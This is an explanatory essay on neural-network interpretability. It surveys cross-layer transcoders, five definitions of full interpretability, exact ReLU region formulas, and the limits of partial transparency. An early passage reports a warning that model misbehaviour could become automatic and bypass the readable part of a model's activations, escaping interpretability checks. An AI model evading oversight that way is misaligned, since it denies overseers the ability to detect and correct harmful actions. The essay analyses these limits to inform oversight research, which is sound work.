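A LessWrong post on cross-layer transcoders argues that their training encourages them to skip steps. Suppose feature A activates feature B in the original model, and B then affects the output. A cross-layer transcoder can let A write B's contribution directly, which avoids the penalty for activating B. The prediction stays the same, but the intermediate step disappears from the graph. In a possible example from Ameisen and colleagues, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers of a per-layer graph but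 not in the cross-layer one.

The size of the unexplained part does not reliably indicate its importance. The J-space is a small fraction of the activations, yet it accounts for most of the effect on multi-step answers, so an 11.5% reconstruction error could contain whatever determines a rare but harmful action. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, with enough training, misbehaviour could become automatic and bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish text does.

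Each behaviour has to be tested separately to see whether the readable part is enough to explain it, and the result can depend on how the task is posed. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was given fixed-width text. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and replacing the numbers in its J-space changed the answer to 65. When it continued the text instead, it still broke the line in the right place despite the same replacement.

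## What full mathematical interpretability requires

Explanations of language models always leave something out, such as reconstruction errors or the reasons behind the attention weights. Some researchers have tried to build or describe networks with nothing left unexplained. A strict definition requires every operation and every trained parameter to have a stated role in a procedure that people understand from input to output. But researchers have not agreed on a definition, and five published proposals set very different tests.

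Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call a model interpretable if it gives its decision boundary as an explicit formula, which they require to match the network exactly. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, instead want every unit to correspond to something a person recognises. Zhang and colleagues call their scattering network "fully interpretable" before fine-tuning, because its weights implement a known algorithm.

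Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, make a fourth proposal, that a model's parameters must have a clear meaning, capture everything the model has learned about the task, and support explanations that are both faithful and intelligible. Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, look for a second model that is close to the original and simpler by the user's own measure, rather than trying to read the original.

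| Standard | Source | Model that meets it or comes near | What can remain unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact formula | Chu and colleagues | Any ReLU network, tested with 10 to 22 hidden neurons | What the formulas have in common |
| Every unit matches a recognisable pattern | Pan and Zhang | A digit classifier with 30 filters | Whether the person described the pattern correctly |
| Every parameter has a role in an explicit algorithm | Zhang and colleagues | A scattering network before fine-tuning | What training changes afterwards |
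| A faithful and intelligible explanation | Pinto and Paquette | A detector of learner behaviour with 132 patterns | Whether people can use the explanations |
| A close and simple surrogate | Colombini and colleagues | A digit classifier built from 170 image patches | How the original model works |

### One formula per region

A network with two hidden neurons shows what an exact formula looks like:

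$$f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1).$$

If $x$ is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on, so the output is $x$. Above 1, both are on, and the output is $x-(x-1)=1$. These three formulas describe the network completely, and so does the phrase "clip $x$ to the range from 0 to 1". Two neurons have four on-off combinations, but here the second can't be on while the first is off, because no number is both above 1 and below 0.

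Larger ReLU networks work the same way. Once we know which neurons are on, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so all the layers collapse into one weighted sum. Chu and colleagues call the list of on-off states a *configuration*. They prove that the inputs with the same configuration form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Everywhere in that region, the network computes

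$$F(x)=\operatorname{softmax}(\hat Wx+\hat b)$$

with the same $\hat W$ and $\hat b$. If the activation function has $k$ linear pieces and the network has $N$ hidden neurons, there are at most $k^N$ regions.

Their method, OpenBox, finds these formulas by running the trained network on its training examples. Whenever an example produces a new configuration, OpenBox multiplies out the weights to get $\hat W$ and $\hat b$ and records the inequalities that bound the region. The entries of $\hat W$ show how each pixel counts towards each class, and the inequalities show why the image belongs to that region.

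Exactness has practical advantages. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME's local approximations on networks that classify photographs of clothing. On coats and pullovers, LIME's predictions were very different from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1, although they were supposed to be probabilities. OpenBox reproduced every prediction and, for about half of the images, gave identical explanations for an image and its nearest neighbour. Blanking the pixels that OpenBox weighted most heavily also changed the network's predictions more than blanking those that LIME weighted most heavily.

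### When exact formulas are hard to read

The number of formulas grows quickly. One network in the OpenBox experiments had two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, which allow 4,194,304 configurations, but Chu and colleagues found 266. Two clothing networks with 10 hidden neurons had 78 and 23 configurations of a possible 1,024. The actual counts are much lower than the limit because the state of a later neuron depends strongly on the earlier ones.

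The list still contains more numbers than the network it explains. The 22-neuron network has 132 weights and biases, while its 266 formulas have six numbers each, or 1,596 in total, not counting the boundaries. The network with 78 configurations has 6,304 parameters, and its formulas require over 120,000 numbers.

A long list can also hide a simple procedure. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the layer

$$t(x)=2\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-4\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

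rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. It folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. Ten such layers in a row have only 20 neurons but produce $2^{10}=1{,}024$ linear pieces, with slopes of $1{,}024$ or $-1{,}024$. A reader who receives the 1,024 formulas may never notice that "fold and stretch, ten times" describes the whole network.

Having few formulas doesn't guarantee clarity either. In one of the networks for telling coats from pullovers, a single region contained 98% of the training images, so one formula with a weight for every pixel handled nearly all of them. That network was readable because Chu and colleagues had trained it with nonnegative, sparse weights, which picked out collars and shoulders. Without this constraint, the network still had exact formulas, but they concede that it had "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand".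 The constraint lowered test accuracy only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

OpenBox also lists only regions that contain training examples. It can add a region when a new image falls outside the list, but until then the list doesn't describe what the network does there. In the worst case, every image has its own region and therefore its own formula. The digit classifier that Colombini and colleagues wanted to explain has 37,578 nonlinear operations. If each had only two states, there could be up to 2^37,578 configurations, a number with more than 11,000 digits.

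### Patterns that a person approves

Pan and Zhang define interpretability as a relation between two systems. System B is $\delta$-interpretable by system A on a given input if A can process that input through a sequence of intermediate results that match B's:

$$\operatorname{dist}\bigl(x_i^{(a)},x_i^{(b)}\bigr)<\delta\quad\text{for every step } i.$$

A may have steps that B lacks. A model is *completely human-interpretable* if A is a person and the match holds, ideally for every input.

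Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can write down a person's intermediate results. Pan and Zhang point out that someone might recognise a 4 as an angle crossed by a line, as a stroke joined to a plus sign, or at a glance without noticing any parts. They therefore rely on a user's judgement, training one layer at a time and showing the user where each filter responds in a set of images. The user approves the meaningful filters, which are then frozen. The others are trained again, with penalties for responding too widely and for resembling the approved filters.

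On digits 1, 4 and 7 in three colours, each of the five filters matched a colour or a line direction. On ordinary digits, the network had 10 filters in one layer and 20 in the next, and the example filters Pan and Zhang show respond to slanted lines, corners and arcs. This network classified 98.4% of test images correctly, as did an unconstrained network.

It was also more robust to small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Under one mild attack, its accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 71.2% for the unconstrained network. Pan and Zhang attribute this to interpretability, but a network trained only to have sparse features scored 77.7%, so sparsity could explain most of the gain.

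The procedure is weaker than the definition, which requires the whole sequence of steps to match a person's. The user judges each filter separately, so they could approve a filter for horizontal lines and another for corners without agreeing with how the last layer combines them. Training on a layer also stops when a round brings no new approvals, even if some filters remain unapproved.

### A detector made of readable patterns

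Pinto and Paquette avoid having to name learned features by starting with features that already have names. Their network detects "gaming the system", in which students get through exercises by guessing or by extracting answers from the hints. The data come from 59 students who used an algebra tutoring program for a school year. Each example is a sequence of five actions, described by yes-or-no features such as "asked for help" or "entered a similar answer".

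The network has one convolutional layer, whose filters are patterns covering up to three consecutive actions. Four penalties keep these patterns readable:

- Every weight must be close to 0 or 1. The penalty $|w^2-w|$ is zero only at those two values.
- Each action should involve few features.
- Each action can have at most one type: a request for help, a correct answer or an incorrect answer.
- A pattern can't combine features that never occur together, such as features of a help request and features of an attempted answer.

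The last layer has no learned weights, so the patterns contain everything the network has learned. The layer divides each pattern's score by the number of 1s in the pattern and applies a threshold just below 1. A pattern with four 1s scores 0.75 if three of its features are present, which is below the threshold, and 1 if all four are. The network classifies an input as gaming if any pattern matches completely.

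The constraints made training difficult. After a while the gradients vanished and the network stopped learning, so Pinto and Paquette restarted parts of the training 50 times and saved the useful patterns. Most of the saved patterns were duplicates or special cases of others. Removing these left 210 patterns, and the final network uses 132 of them.

The table compares it with a set of 13 patterns that researchers built earlier with a human expert's help. Precision is the share of reported cases that are really gaming, and recall is the share of gaming cases that the model detects. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

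| Model | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 132 learned patterns | 0.319 | 0.324 | 0.422 |
| Expert model with 13 patterns | 0.330 | 0.307 | 0.528 |

The network's accuracy was 90.9%, but only about 6% of the test examples show gaming, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 94%. On kappa, a more informative measure here, the network did better than an early machine learning model (0.218) and worse than a later, less transparent one that used features based on the expert's reasoning (0.376).

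Pinto and Paquette have a strong case that their explanations are faithful, because no other learned parameters affect the output. It is still uncertain whether the explanations are intelligible. A teacher could easily follow one match, for instance that a student searched for the final hint, guessed wrongly and then repeated the guess. But the learned patterns contain 12 features on average, compared with about five for the expert's. The whole list has nearly 1,600 conditions and includes none of the expert's patterns.

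Pinto and Paquette plan to test how well people understand the network by asking them to predict its output and to say what change to the input would alter it. They acknowledge that the method depends on carefully designed features, which many tasks lack. The hard part of feature extraction was done before training began.

### A simple stand-in for a complex model

Colombini and colleagues define explanation relative to a user. Model $\beta$ explains model $\alpha$ at level $\varepsilon$ if the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ is no more complex than $\alpha$. The user gives each building block a complexity score, and a model's complexity is the sum of its blocks' scores.

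The two models may take different kinds of input, so the user also chooses which translations between them to allow. These translations must be GENEOs, which can't exaggerate differences between inputs. For a translation $l$ of the input and a translation $m$ of the answer back again, the cost is

$$\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}d\Bigl(m\bigl(f_\beta(l(x))\bigr),f_\alpha(x)\Bigr),$$

and the distance is the lowest cost that any permitted pair of translations can reach. When both models take the same images and output labels, this is simply the share of images on which they disagree.

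They tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a CNN as the model to explain. One stand-in cuts 170 small patches from training images, finds how well each patch matches a new image at its best position, and scores each digit by a weighted sum of these matches. The table also includes an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons.

| Model | Trained parameters | Nonlinear operations | Accuracy (%) |
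|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 228,010 | 37,578 | 97.8 |
| 170 patches | 1,710 | 180 | 95.3 |
| Ordinary network | 15,910 | 30 | 94.1 |

The patch model is simpler than the ordinary network when measured by parameters, but more complex when measured by nonlinear operations. Neither the count of 1,710 parameters nor the count of nonlinear operations includes the pixels in the patches, which a reader would also need.

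The patch model explains one way to recognise digits, but the CNN may use another. Colombini and colleagues trained both models on the true labels, so their answers would be similar even if they used unrelated methods. They report that the two models agree on 92.4% of images. This is slightly too low for the reported accuracies, because two models that are right on 95.3% and 97.8% of the same images must agree on at least 93.1% of them. Colombini and colleagues may have measured agreement on different images or calculated it differently.

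The simplicity condition can also be trivial. If the user can't see inside the original model, Colombini and colleagues assign it infinite complexity, so every stand-in the user can describe counts as simpler.

### The argument against partial transparency

Colombini and colleagues measure the complexity of a particular way of computing a function, since the same function can have several. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods, for example. This fact is also central to a general argument that partial transparency can't explain a network's output:

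- The output depends on the whole composition $g(\phi(x))$.
- The overall function doesn't fix the meaning of its parts.
- Understanding one part leaves the other free.
- Therefore, someone who understands only one part doesn't understand why the network gave its output.

A network's output depends on the whole composition, but one part can still limit it. In the digit example, the head for "9" had weight 4 on the loop feature, weight 3 on the stroke feature and bias $-5$. If both features lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 2, so the output can't exceed about 0.88, whatever the image or extractor.

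**The function doesn't fix its parts.** For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$g(\phi(x))=(gA^{-1})(A\phi(x)).$$

One can mix the features in any reversible way and let the head undo the mixing. Let $L$ be the loop feature and $S$ the stroke feature, and replace $L$ with $M=L+S$. The same total is then

$$4L+3S-5=4M-S-5.$$

With $L=0.9$ and $S=0.8$, both sides equal 1.0, and they agree for every other image too. But the stroke's weight has changed from $+3$ to $-1$. Someone who read only the second head might conclude that a stroke counts against "9", although the feature $S$ hasn't changed.

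Because of this identity, a network's parts can't be inferred from its outputs alone, so even a close surrogate can't show how the original model works. But a person studying a particular network has its actual $\phi$ and $g$, and can understand how they compute the function even though other pairs would compute the same one.

The network's design can also rule out most choices of $A$. If $\phi$ ends in a ReLU layer, its existing weights can absorb a reordering of the features or a change of scale, but a general mixture would need an extra layer. Fixed filters and concept labels restrict the choice further. In the example above, $M$ can reach 1.7, so it can't be a yes-or-no concept.

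**Understanding one part of the network does not determine the other.** For a known head $g$, some extractor $\phi$ makes the network compute any given rule $h$ whose outputs $g$ can produce. To prove this, for each image $x$, choose a list of features that $g$ turns into $h(x)$, and let $\phi$ output that list. Then $g(\phi(x))=h(x)$ for every image. The readable head for "9" could therefore be paired with an extractor that makes it respond to pictures of boats. The two encoders for gull photographs are a less extreme case.

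A known extractor leaves fewer possibilities for what the network computes, because any head gives the same output for two inputs with the same features. If $\phi$ averages over the whole image and so discards position, the head gives the same output for a cup on the left as for a cup on the right. Testing also narrows the possibilities, because an extractor that detected boats would fail on ordinary digits. After testing, the network's behaviour is undetermined mostly on inputs unlike the test images.

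The conclusion also depends on assuming that understanding an output means understanding every step that led to it. This assumption is reasonable for a complete explanation of a decision but too strict for narrower questions, as the upper limit of 0.88 shows.

### Whether transparent parts add up

Full interpretability requires more than understanding one part of a network. Understanding every part is sometimes enough. For example, when the features have known meanings and the head is a short weighted sum, a person can easily combine the two explanations.

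The chain of ten folding layers shows how this can fail. Its operators are transparent and its description is short, but small differences in the input grow by a factor of up to 1,024. An input of 0.3 gives 0.8, while 0.3005 gives about 0.29. Someone who understands every fold still has to calculate the result, because no step helps them guess which inputs produce large outputs.

The explanations of the parts must also be correct when combined. If an extractor encodes the species in its "red wings" feature, as in the leakage example, an explanation that combines the head's weights with the feature's name is false, even if we read the weights correctly.

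Finally, there may be too many parts to combine. Pinto and Paquette use a measure by Rizzo and colleagues called *explanatory potential*, the extent to which the parameters in an explanation account for the model's predictions. They claim 100% for their network, but note that an explanation with high explanatory potential can be too complex for its audience.

Transparent parts make a whole network interpretable only if their meanings match where they connect and the combined explanation is short enough to use. Transparency of the parts doesn't guarantee either condition, so researchers have to test the whole explanation, for example by asking people to use it to predict the network's output on new inputs.

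### Partial transparency for a stated purpose

One could reply that few people need to understand everything. The developers of the comment filter needed to know only that identity words lowered the toxicity score. Chu and colleagues needed the formula for only one region to explain why a network mistook a coat for a pullover. A scattered pattern on the coat overlapped with pixels that counted towards "pullover".

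This reply works best when the purpose is to find a fault. Showing that a network has no faults is harder, because one could be in the part that nobody understands. Partial knowledge is still enough if the transparent part guarantees the property in question. For example, if the first layer blocks a frequency, that frequency has no effect on the network's output. But a sensible weight on "webbed feet" in the head doesn't guarantee that the network responds to feet.

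Anyone relying on partial transparency should therefore state what they want to know and show that the transparent part is enough to answer it. That means making a specific claim, such as "no input can push this score above 0.88", rather than only saying that the last layer is readable.

### Whether full transparency is possible at scale

Another reply is that full transparency may be impossible, or useless, for large networks. Having a person approve 30 filters is already slow. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer language model has 10 million features. At one minute per feature, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to check them all once, and nobody could take in the resulting 10 million descriptions as a whole.

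Accuracy is another obstacle. Every filter weight has an explicit role in the scattering network that Zhang and colleagues start from, but the network was much less accurate on photographs of materials before unrestricted fine-tuning than after it. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) describes this as a dilemma between trained models, which are flexible but too hard to interpret, and constructed models, which are interpretable but too inflexible.

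As a compromise, the paper proposes *hypernetworks*, networks that generate the weights of other networks. They tend to produce regular weight patterns and let researchers control the generated network's complexity. A trained hypernetwork could also construct correct models for input sizes not seen in training. This is promising for studying small algorithms, but it isn't evidence that the method would work for photographs or text.

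Large networks may still have a readable description despite these difficulties. The ten folding layers have 1,024 formulas but can be described in a few words, and researchers found the Fourier method in the modular addition network only by analysing weights that had looked meaningless. A large network might similarly contain regularities that make it much simpler than a list of its parts suggests. But recognising materials or continuing a text may depend on so many separate facts that every accurate description is long.

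The difficulty of fully interpreting large networks doesn't make partial transparency sufficient. If a hospital needs to know that a classifier will never rely on a scanner's label, and only a full account of the classifier could establish this, the lack of that account is a reason not to give the assurance. The hospital could instead remove the labels from the images or choose a smaller model that people can check in full.
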